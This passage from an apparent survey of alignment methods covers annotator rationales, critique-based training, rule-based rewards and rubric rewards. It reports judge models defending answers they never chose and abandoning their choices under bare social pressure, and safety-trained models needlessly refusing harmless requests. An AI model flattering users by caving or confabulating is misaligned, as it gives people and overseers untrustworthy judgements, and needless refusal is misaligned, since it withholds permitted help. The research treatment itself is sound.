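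The 91% figure makes people's reasons look worse than the table does. Of the 111 justifications for undetected swaps that were specific enough to trace, 69 (62%) described the answer the participant had actually chosen. These participants apparently remembered something about their choice and wrote it down even though it didn't match the text in front of them. Nine of the 50 participants didn't object to any swaps during the task but described them in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have gone along with the page out of politeness rather than sincerely inventing a reason.

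Many of the choices were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Professional platforms often keep both answers on the screen, which should make a swap easier to spot. The experiment shows that people can write a plausible reason for a choice they did not make. But nobody secretly swaps answers in ordinary annotation, and the experiment doesn't measure how often people invent reasons for their actual choices.

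### Judges that can argue for either answer

Replacing people with judge models does not remove the problem. Wu asked 15 models to compare 200 pairs of answers and explain each choice, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. With their earlier reasoning still in view, nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

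In one case, DeepSeek-V3 preferred response B because it turned the conversation towards practical steps, and called response A unhelpful and repetitive. When falsely told that it had chosen A, the model wrote that A was focused and directly addressed the user's request, while B introduced a confusing tangent. Models were more likely to defend a choice they hadn't made when their original preference was weak.

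Wu repeated the test with only the choice, and no reasoning, in the model's earlier message. Four of the 15 models accepted the false report significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1 going from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models caught almost every false report with or without their reasoning, and one accepted fewer when its reasoning was missing. In the four models whose acceptance rose, a written reason helped protect the record of the decision, however that reason had been produced.

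Social pressure had a much larger effect. In this test, Wu reported the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the 13 models with usable results, the median switching rate was 91.4%. Wu's message contained no argument for switching, though changing one's mind can be reasonable, especially in a close case. Models that had reliably corrected a false report of their choice gave up the same choice when someone disagreed with it. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may switch less often.

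If a model can explain either verdict this readily, its explanation is weak evidence of what produced the verdict. Wu also cites research in which experimenters inserted concepts into models' internal activity, and even the best models detected them only 20% of the time.

### Opinions formed on the spot

Annotators sometimes have no prior reason to report. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which a person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that people had no real preference in 25 of the cases and made one up on the spot in another 14. They looked only at inconsistent ratings, so these numbers don't show how common either problem is.

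An annotator who had to explain the three scores for the greeting would probably have produced filler. When someone forms a preference on the spot, the reason for it could be more informative. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer may have looked balanced the first time and evasive the second. If so, both reasons were real when the person had them, but neither would reliably predict that person's next rating. Recording both would at least show the developer the need for a rule about when a model should decline to take a side.

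Asking people to approve the rule does not fully remove the doubt. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and that the wording may affect whether they agree. Their example is "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", which they treat as logically equivalent. The two are not quite equivalent, since a model could avoid deceiving anyone by refusing to answer. They did not test people's support for such principles, but they propose checking whether people endorse the same principle in different words, and whether this support predicts what people choose when two principles conflict.

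The same doubt applies to the survey by Bell and colleagues, in which about 80% of participants preferred one constitution to another. Some may have chosen the list that sounded more principled. A vote to ratify a constitution would mean more if the voters had first seen cases in which following it meant giving something up.

### What a reason can still do

"Reason" can mean what led an annotator to choose an answer, or what makes that answer better. The experiments cast doubt on people's reports of what led them to choose. A justification can be sound even if it played no part in the choice, and other people can assess it without knowing why the annotator chose the answer. Holmes had said that drivers must get out of their vehicles. Cardozo showed that following this rule could put a driver in danger, and he did not need to know what had led Holmes to it.

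Wu's 200 justifications give some idea of how well this reply works in practice. If the developer kept each participant's original choice and compared it with the justification, the 42 justifications that described the rejected answer would often fail the check, for example because they mentioned a list of steps that the chosen answer didn't have. The 69 that described the chosen answer could pass if what they said was true. But the 71 vague ones would give a checker almost nothing to check, because a reason has to be specific before anyone can check or contest it.

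Even a true and specific reason can hide a bias. An annotator who always picks the answer on the right could honestly write that the aspirin answer offers relief at once. The developer could check that reason against the answer and find nothing wrong. To find the bias, the developer would have to show the annotator the same pair in the opposite order and see whether the choice changed. Nisbett and Wilson likewise discovered the effect of position by comparing shoppers' choices rather than by asking them about it.

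A stated reason can also be used to check the later choices of the person who gave it. Schauer argues that giving a reason commits a judge in later cases, and his argument does not depend on the reason having caused the decision. If an annotator's later choice contradicts their stated reason, a reviewer can ask them to point to a relevant difference, change one of the choices or withdraw the reason.

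However, an annotator held to an invented reason might come to believe it. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people given the wrong photograph carried the false preference into later choices, and in which secretly reversing people's answers to a political survey changed how they intended to vote. The annotator's judgements would then be consistent but follow a standard that began as an accident. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the reason is good before it becomes a rule.

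Who should decide whether to adopt a reason depends on the annotator's role. If annotators are applying a company's policy, the developer can adopt a good reason wherever it came from. If they are speaking for a public, the developer can't treat a reason that one of them made up as the public's view, so the people they represent should have a chance to reject it. If they are reporting their own taste, the objection matters most, because the developer wants to know what each person really responds to so it can predict what else they would like.

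Rationales are therefore much better for justifying a choice or proposing a rule than for explaining why the annotator made the choice. They are still some evidence about causes, since most of the traceable justifications in Wu's study described the answer people had chosen. But a developer who needs to know the cause should test it by changing one feature of the answers at a time.

If an annotator had no real preference, or would defend the opposite choice a minute later, the label is as doubtful as the reason, so none of this is an argument for bare labels. Wu mainly criticizes the labels, and in another experiment, flipping a tenth of the labels barely changed a reward model's measured accuracy.

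### Stating the criteria first

Wu suggests that annotators state their criteria before choosing, but did not test this. For example, before reading two answers about a headache, an annotator might write that a good answer gives an immediate step to take and names the symptoms that call for a doctor. The annotator could not have invented these criteria to defend the choice, because the choice came later. The annotator might still ignore the criteria and choose on instinct, but a reviewer could check the chosen answer against them.

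However, thinking about reasons first can make a choice worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the students tasted five jams, and half of them wrote down why they liked or disliked each one before rating it. The others explained in writing why they had chosen their university subject. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for students who had not analysed the jams and only 0.11 for those who had.

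Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, which then determine the choice. The students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had written. Unlike the shoppers who chose stockings, the students may have reported their reasons accurately, but being asked for reasons had changed their preferences.

The evidence that this does harm is limited. According to the MIT Press Reader, most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have forgotten some of the differences. In an early version, five students gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more with the experts, but five is too few to be conclusive. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a changed attitude could be better informed and less impulsive, but suggest that the change can have bad consequences.

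A second experiment by Wilson and Schooler is closer to annotation with a checklist. They asked 243 students to choose between university courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither. Evaluating many attributes seems to have made the courses look more alike. An annotator with a long list of criteria could similarly overlook the one serious flaw in an answer.

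So stating criteria first may spoil the information the developer wants when annotators report their own taste. It is easier to justify when annotators apply a policy, because the developer wants the policy to override their first reaction. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving annotators concrete criteria with examples, asking about each quality separately, and telling them which qualities take priority, such as accuracy over fluency. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that someone with no view doesn't have to invent one.

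Criteria written in advance can fail in a case nobody foresaw, as Holmes's rule did when Pokora reached the crossing. Suppose both headache answers offer immediate relief and name the warning signs, but one recommends a drug the user said they are allergic to. The annotator should be able to choose the other answer and record that the criteria didn't cover allergies. Even if the annotator chose by instinct, a reviewer could confirm the omission by reading the criteria and the user's message.

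## How do critique-based methods use criticism, and does any of it last?

A reviewer who notices that an answer recommends a drug the user is allergic to can write down what is wrong with the answer as well as overrule the annotator. Such a critique shows the writer what to change and doesn't require a second answer for comparison. Developers use critiques to rewrite answers, to help graders spot faults and to train models directly, but most developers then discard them.

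### Rewriting an answer under a principle

Constitutional AI begins with self-criticism. Suppose one of its principles were "offer a step the user can take at once, and name the signs that call for a doctor". The first stage would handle the headache question like this:

1. The model answers, "Take an aspirin."
2. The program instructs the model to find ways in which this answer breaks the principle. The model writes that the answer gives no dose and names no warning signs.
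3. The program instructs the model to rewrite the answer. The model writes, "Take aspirin at the dose on the packet, and get medical help at once if the headache is sudden and severe."
4. The program joins the new answer to the original question and drops the first answer and the critique.
5. After many such rewrites, the researchers train a model to give the rewritten answers straight away.

The 16 principles Bai and colleagues wrote all concerned harm. They applied the procedure to 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The answer to each prompt went through four rounds of criticism and rewriting, each using a randomly chosen principle. The first rewrite almost always removed most of the harm.

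When Bai and colleagues skipped the critiques and asked for a rewrite directly, small models' rewrites were more harmful, but large models did about as well as before. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its rewrites were still generally less harmful than the original answers. A capable model may not need to describe a fault before fixing it. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might show people how the model was reasoning, but the successful rewrites that followed mistaken critiques are a reason to doubt that the critiques show this.

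### From a principle back to a label

The second stage turns the principles into preference labels. The model from the first stage writes two answers to a prompt, and the program asks another model which answer better fits one randomly chosen principle. The probabilities this model assigns to the two answers, such as 0.8 for the aspirin answer and 0.2 for the doctor answer, become the label. The program trains a reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then runs reinforcement learning as usual.

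The reward model isn't given the principle behind each label. Suppose half the comparisons like the headache pair used a principle about quick relief and gave the aspirin answer 0.9, while the other half used a principle about caution and gave it 0.2. The reward model would fit these labels best by predicting 0.55, which is nearly a tie, although each principle clearly favoured one answer. Bai and colleagues did find that mixing principles made the reward model more robust than using a single principle throughout. They could also change a principle and generate new labels without paying people to start again.

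They also tried having the judging model reason step by step before it chose. The written reasoning usually committed the model to one answer, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Training on these labels made the final model's answers more extreme, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. The reward model therefore didn't receive the reasoning or most of the confidence that came with it.

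### Critics that help a grader

A critique can also change a label before anyone records it. An annotator who thinks the aspirin answer is fine may reconsider after reading that it gives no dose. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write such critiques by imitating people's critiques of summaries. One critique in their data pointed out that a summary had set a story in a medieval kingdom when it took place in a video game. People who could read a model's critiques found about 50% more faults than people working alone. They also found the intended fault 50% more often in summaries written to mislead.

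Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could detect faults in answers with how well they could describe them. They found no clear sign that description was catching up with detection as models got larger, so a model may detect faults that it doesn't describe. An annotator therefore can't be sure that an answer is sound just because the critic reports no faults.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and wrote a description of each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code on whether each critique caught the planted bug, invented others or complained about trivial points. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write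 critiques that the reward model would score highly. CriticGPT therefore learned what makes criticism good from ratings, even though it wrote its own criticism in words.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time when the bugs were ChatGPT's own. When the bugs were planted, CriticGPT caught substantially more than the contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. But CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques were more thorough than contractors working alone, and they made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone.

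The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second annotator gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison probably overstates CriticGPT's effect, because the first group included only answers in which it had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have accepted false criticisms. Still, CriticGPT found hundreds of errors that the original annotators had missed.

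McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better ratings led to a better model, and they warn that a critic could introduce new biases. For example, a critic that always flags missing doses might lead annotators to mark down every answer that doesn't give a dose, even when the user asked only whether aspirin is safe to take with coffee. The annotators would be applying a standard nobody had chosen, and the ratings would not show where it came from.

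### Editing from written comments

Using a critique to adjust a rating still reduces the critique to a number. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on the text of critiques. NVIDIA collected comments of 50 to 250 words on single answers, alongside the comparisons that later researchers used to study rationales. Other annotators rewrote some of the answers in response to the comments. The researchers then trained one model to write similar comments and another to edit answers. For the headache question, one model would write the aspirin answer, a second would comment that it gives no dose, and a third would add the dose.

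On Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, these two models raised one language model's score from 85.0 to 87.0 and another's from 62.4 to 74.8. To test whether the comments mattered, Wang and colleagues trained an editor that received none. It scored 84.5, slightly below the unedited answers, while a comparable editor with comments scored 86.4. On a test with simpler questions, the editor without comments scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4. The Arena Hard scores have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so this is modest evidence that comments help with hard questions and not with easy ones. It fits Constitutional AI's finding that large models could often improve an answer without a critique.

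Both human annotators and the editing model had trouble following comments. Some annotators ignored the comments and made whatever edits they thought were needed, and NVIDIA had to have this work redone. An early version of the model left about 30% of answers unchanged despite clear suggestions for improvement.

In a final experiment, the researchers used the whole system to improve answers to about 22,000 prompts, then trained other models to write the improved answers directly. One model's Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 88.8, with no comments or editing when answering. The comments had helped produce its training examples, but the examples contained only prompts and final answers.

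### Learning to do without the critic

A model can get better at responding to criticism without getting better at answering the first time. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this when they rewarded a model for both its first answer and its revision. They developed two methods to improve the first answer.

In self-distillation, the model answers a question, reads a critique and revises its answer. Training then changes how likely the model is to give the revised answer when it sees only the original question. The size of the change depends on

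advantage = score of the revised answer − average score of the first answers.

If the first answers about headaches average 0.3 and a revision scores 0.9, subtracting that average gives the revision an advantage of 0.6, so training makes it more likely. Subtracting the revisions' own average is more common, but if every revision scored 0.9, the advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the cases where criticism worked best.

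Feedback modelling trains the model to predict the critique by adding −log P(critique | question, answer) to the training loss, much as Just and colleagues did with rationales. A model that can predict "this answer gives no dose" has learned something about what is wrong with the answer, and can also criticise its own drafts later.

The table compares first answers from models trained in different ways. The puzzle and mathematics results are shares of correct answers, and the writing results are scores from 1 to 10.

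| Test | Before training | Scores only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics (MATH500, trained on DAPO) | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Stories (LitBench) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Varied writing (WritingBench) | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

The gains were largest when the test closely resembled the training tasks. To test whether the words mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with the sentence "Your previous answer was correct" or "Your previous answer was incorrect". Self-distillation was then much less effective, which is good evidence that a model can learn more from a written critique than from a verdict alone. However, the critic was a language model with 235 billion parameters and the learner had 8 billion, so the critiques may have passed on the larger model's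 knowledge of how to solve the problems, and comments from ordinary annotators might help less.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related method in which the model acts as its own teacher. Training compares the model's word-by-word predictions with and without feedback, such as a judge's remarks or a program's error message, and adjusts the model to make the better-informed predictions without the feedback. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that this depends on the model's existing ability to interpret feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) states the further assumption that the model does at least as well with the feedback as without it.

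A bad critique can break that assumption. Suppose a critic objects to any mention of painkillers, and the model's revised answer to the headache question offers no relief. In Song and colleagues' method, a low score for the revision would make the advantage negative and discourage the model from repeating that answer. A method that only copies the better-informed predictions has no such check.

### How much do words add to a choice?

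Song and colleagues compared a critique with a verdict on one answer. A survey from August 2026, *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, instead uses HelpSteer3's comparisons between answers. It measures, in bits, how much one annotator's choice, score and written reason reduce a simple classifier's uncertainty about which answer the majority preferred. The choice alone supplied most of the information, and the score and the reason added only a little.

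This result is close to unavoidable. Suppose the majority prefers each answer equally often, so there is 1 bit to learn, and a single annotator agrees with the majority 90% of the time. That annotator's choice supplies 0.53 bits, so any other information can add at most 0.47. Two things raise agreement in HelpSteer3. The annotator belongs to the group whose majority the classifier has to predict, and NVIDIA kept only the judgements that agreed most. The analysis shows that a choice predicts other choices well, but it doesn't show that a choice reveals the standard behind them.

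The written reasons were much better at predicting how strongly an annotator preferred an answer, adding about 0.89 bits of information beyond the choice itself. When the researchers shuffled the reasons between annotators, this fell to about zero. Some of the information may come from phrases such as "slightly better", which repeat the score. According to the survey, written feedback also explains why annotators disagree, but the test in its appendix used only the text of the two answers, so it doesn't support that claim.

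The survey concludes that labels are efficient for teaching a model the general direction of people's preferences, while words are more useful for correcting a particular fault. Its own evidence for the claim about words is weak. The difference between the comments on two answers was only weakly aligned with the difference between the answers themselves, with an average similarity of 0.07, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Song and colleagues' experiment with one-word verdicts supports the conclusion better.

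The headache pair shows why the conclusion is plausible. Neither answer gives a dose, so labels on that pair can't teach a model to give one, but a critique can point out the omission.

### What remains after the update

In Constitutional AI, a single principle can prompt thousands of critiques, and it remains after the program discards them. People can also amend it. When Bai and colleagues trained a model for too long, it began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to most hostile prompts. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the model's behaviour seemed to improve. But they did this after reading the model's answers, and the procedure had no step for turning critiques into new principles.

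In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead make the habit of criticism last. Their models receive a list of principles with each prompt, draft an answer, criticise it under those principles and write a final version. In training, each list contained 8 to 15 principles drawn from a pool of 125, so that a model would learn to apply whatever list it received. The researchers then tested one model on principles not used in its training. A judge model preferred its answers to those of a model trained with Constitutional AI in 77% of comparisons, even though both had the new principles in their prompts. On finance questions, the figure was 59%.

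A developer can therefore change a principle without retraining the model, and a user can read how the model applied it. The researchers acknowledge that the written critique may not reflect what produced the final answer. Each critique also applies to only one draft. If the model makes an exception to "be concise" to include a warning about a sudden headache, the list of principles stays the same, and the model has to resolve the conflict again in the next conversation where it comes up.

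Some systems carry past decisions forward, but not the critiques behind them. In *ConsistRM*, by Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a judge model compares the same two answers eight times in each round of training and writes a critique each time. The program scores each verdict as −1 or +1, averages the scores, and adds the average of its labels from earlier rounds. If the current average is −0.2 and the past average is 0.5, the total is 0.3, so the earlier labels outweigh the current verdicts. Critiques that resemble the others earn a small bonus, but the program carries forward only the label.

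Criticism can outlast the update if someone turns it into general guidance. Bell and colleagues did this with the reasons attached to labels when they built Grounded Constitutional AI. For example, one annotator's praise for an answer's detailed plan became "Provide a clear and detailed plan or outline to enhance helpfulness". HelpSteer3's comments on more than 80,000 answers could be used the same way. But the method produces its list from a fixed batch of reasons, so a later objection has no effect until someone runs the method again.

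The method in Gallego's *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) comes closest to continuous accumulation. A language model writes a text, and a second model criticises it using a rubric that the first model can't see. The first model then writes a general lesson into a new or existing text file. For example, a complaint that a text's second paragraph lacked imagery mixing the senses became a principle about blending colours and sounds. Before its next task, the model looks through the file names and reads the files that seem relevant. The method involves no training, so the lessons stay in words that people can read and correct.

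For the headache question, the model might save "give a dose and name the warning signs". If the critic later complained about a list of warning signs in an answer about hiccups, the model could change the note to "name the warning signs if the symptom can be serious". This is much like a court distinguishing a precedent, except that the new wording replaces the old, so a developer would have to keep earlier versions of the file to see what had changed and which complaint had caused it.

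In a short test, three language models each did three related tasks in a row. After two rounds of feedback, they matched or beat versions of themselves that could check every draft against the rubric. In a longer test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 12 tasks of mixed kinds and built up eight files. It averaged 0.78 on the last task of each kind, compared with 0.52 without feedback or memory.

That is a large improvement, but the test involved one model and a dozen tasks. Gallego expects that a model might struggle to find the right file among thousands. The comparison also doesn't show that general lessons work better than storing the original critiques, because the model without memory received no criticism.

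The test also began with a finished standard, written as rubrics, and the model's notes gradually recovered what the rubrics contained. The second model never read those notes. If a note had improved on the rubric, the model taking the notes would probably have lost points for following it.

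## How do rule-based rewards and rubrics put a standard into the reward?

Gallego's model had to infer an existing rubric from criticism. Developers can also compute the reward directly from a written standard. The standard is then written before anyone judges an answer, and developers can change a rule without paying for new labels.

### Turning a policy into a score

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted OpenAI's models to refuse harmful requests politely and to answer harmless ones. They had found labels a clumsy way to convey such a policy. In one experiment, annotators ranking answers to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Fixing such a problem or changing the policy often means collecting new labels.

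Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from 2022, was a forerunner. Its developers also wrote rules, but they relied on people to apply them. They collected more than 14,000 annotated conversations and trained a separate reward model to detect rule violations. Mu and colleagues gave the checking to a language model:

1. The researchers start from a policy that defines which requests are unsafe and how the model should respond to each kind: refuse briefly, decline with sympathy, or comply.
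2. They break the policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "Response contains a short apology."
3. For each kind of request, they write rules that rank combinations of propositions. When the model should refuse, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and any refusal ranks above an answer that gives the user the forbidden material.
4. A judge model reads each answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true.
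5. A program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the score from an ordinary reward model, which the researchers have trained on labels about helpfulness.

With φ for each probability and w for its weight, the last step is

total reward = ordinary reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ.

Suppose a user asks for help with a crime, and the ordinary reward model gives 1.2 to a refusal that scolds the user and 1.0 to a polite refusal. The rules have weights of −2 for judgmental language and +1 for a short apology, and each weight is multiplied by a judge model's probability that the answer has that feature. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for the scolding refusal, its total is 1.2 − 1.8 + 0.1 = −0.5. If they are 0.05 and 0.95 for the polite refusal, its total is 1.0 − 0.1 + 0.95 = 1.85, so the polite refusal now scores higher.

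The researchers fitted the weights to ranked examples. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four answers to order, such as one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with forbidden content. The loss for each pair is

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer).

The polite refusal leads by 2.35, so its loss is 0. If it led by only 0.4, the loss would be 0.6 and the program would adjust the weights. Each kind of request has about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled just 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the judge model's instructions. The largest judge model judged about 94% of the propositions in these answers correctly, and the smallest about 44%.

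The weights don't directly show how much each rule mattered to OpenAI, because they also correct for the ordinary reward model. If that model already gave judgmental language low scores, the rule against it would need a smaller penalty. The rules are therefore a better guide to the standard than the weights are.

### Rules compared with labels

Mu and colleagues compared three models trained on the same helpfulness labels. One was also trained on human safety labels, and another with the rule-based reward. Members of the research team judged the models' answers without knowing which model had produced them. The last column is the F1 score of the other two, a kind of average that falls sharply if either number is low.

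| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules gave the best balance, but the helpfulness-only model, which had no safety training, came within 1.3 points. On a harder test of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, 69% of that model's answers had no forbidden content, compared with 96% for the model trained with the rules and almost 100% for the one trained on human labels. The F1 score also gives equal weight to unsafe answers and needless refusals. A developer who thinks one dangerous answer is much worse than one needless refusal could reasonably prefer the model trained on human labels.

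The first model trained on the human labels in this comparison refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The annotators knew the policy, had done similar work for months, and had instructions to collect varied answers to each prompt. But the instructions didn't specify how often those answers should include a refusal when the request was harmless. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among their answers, so the reward model's training data had few examples of a refusal ranked below another answer. The researchers had to add bad refusals by hand before they could train a usable model.

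The annotators may well have followed the written policy, but the reward model did not learn most of what the policy required about harmless requests. A rule in the reward avoids this problem because the judge model checks every answer generated during training and can penalise the first needless refusal.

Rules can also compensate for outdated labels. When Mu and colleagues added the rule-based reward to a reward model trained on outdated safety data, the model trained with the combined reward gave safer answers and refused fewer harmless requests.

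The method needs rules that a judge model can check easily. It also needs people to have settled the policy first, which Mu and colleagues assume has happened. They expect the method to be harder to apply to tasks such as writing a good essay. For these, they suggest using rules for simple requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human labels for qualities that are harder to define, such as coherence.

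### A rubric for every prompt

For many open-ended tasks, no policy lists what a good answer contains. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave each prompt its own rubric. They used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, and each rubric had seven or eight criteria on average. One prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. Its rubric requires the answer to use the right formula, recommend about 150 units and explain why doctors correct only part of the imbalance at first.

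A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. If c is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 for one that it fails, the score is

S = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

When the weights add up to 1, this is the sum of the weights of the criteria that are met. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and warnings about common mistakes 0.9.

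Language models wrote these rubrics, usually from a reference answer that stood in for expert guidance. To see how much it mattered who wrote them, the researchers trained the same small model with different rewards and tested each version on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge model's rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
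| Judge model's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A model with a good reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful as those written by people. The rubrics it wrote without one were hardly better than comparing answers directly with the reference. The expert knowledge seems to come mainly from the reference answer, and the rubric turns that knowledge into criteria a judge model can check.

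HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, so it may favour models trained on rubrics. Results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, are better evidence that the models learned more than how to satisfy a checklist. Training on scientific rubrics also improved those results, by up to 7% in relative terms compared with training on the judge's ratings without rubrics.

None of these baselines is a reward model trained on preference labels, so the experiment doesn't show that rubrics train better models than labels do. Viswanathan and colleagues did make that comparison in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025), and found that checklists worked better. They based their checklists on the ways candidate answers had failed, and used a program to verify some of the items. Xie and colleagues' rubric also beat a reward model, but at recognising good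 answers, not at training a model to write them. The evidence on open-ended tasks therefore favours rubrics, though there is less of it than the number of new rubric methods might suggest.

Rubrics can also supplement rewards that come from automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work that penalised faulty steps in mathematical arguments whose final answers would have passed a check.

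Two of Gunjal and colleagues' other results weaken the case that a rubric supplies a clear standard. The score was slightly higher without the importance categories (38.8% against 37.2%). The most successful method also did not use the formula. It left the weighing of the criteria to the judge model, which received the whole rubric and produced one overall rating from 1 to 10. This is closer to a jury's general verdict after instructions on the law than to a special verdict.

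### How the reasons disappear again

Scoring by formula does resemble a special verdict, with the judge model as the jury and the formula as the judge. Suppose the rubric for the headache question has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A: "Take an aspirin." | Answer B: "See a doctor if it is sudden and severe." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a step the user can take at once | 0.4 | Yes | No |
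| Names signs that call for a doctor | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain words | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The answers have different faults, but the training program receives 0.6 for both. The usual training method compares each score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If a third answer meets every criterion and scores 1, the average is 0.73. Training then makes the third answer more likely and makes A and B equally less likely, by an amount based on their shared gap of 0.13 from the average. The training signal for A does not identify the missing warning signs.

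The model can still learn about warning signs over many examples, because answers that name them will score higher on average. A reward model can learn from bare labels in the same way. But the judge model's findings existed before the program added them up, so a developer can keep them, while an annotator's unrecorded reasons are much harder to get back. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that saves these findings as a verdict and a short written explanation for each criterion.

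Changing the formula can prevent some ties. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked on questions about images, using criteria that several language models proposed and another step merged. An answer that fails any essential criterion scores 0 overall, so it can't make up for a serious failure by doing well on extras. Making the warning signs essential and the immediate step optional would give answer A a score of 0 and leave B with 0.6. But if both criteria were essential, A and B would tie at 0.

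### Using the pattern of results

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, September 2026) introduces Rubric Response Theory, which replaces the weighted sum with a statistical method adapted from educational testing. If two pupils each answer six questions correctly, an examiner can learn more about them from which six each got right.

Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. A small neural network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The theory assumes that an answer has a single hidden quality z, and that

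P(answer meets the criterion) = Φ(a(z − b)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when z = b. The program finds the value of z that best explains the whole pattern of passes and failures, allowing for the fact that most answers are near average, and uses it as the reward.

In the headache example, suppose all three criteria have a discrimination of 1. The criteria for the immediate step and the plain words have a difficulty of 0, so an average answer has an even chance of meeting each one. The criterion for the warning signs has a difficulty of 2, so an average answer has only about a 2% chance of meeting it. If the hidden quality of answers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, answer A gets a reward of about 0.67, and answer B gets about 0.76 because it named the warning signs, which average answers rarely do.

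This calculation doesn't use the developer's weights. The rubric gave the immediate step and the warning signs equal weight, yet B wins because one criterion was harder to meet. A criterion can be hard to meet without being important. For example, a criterion requiring the year aspirin first went on sale would be hard to meet if very few answers included it.

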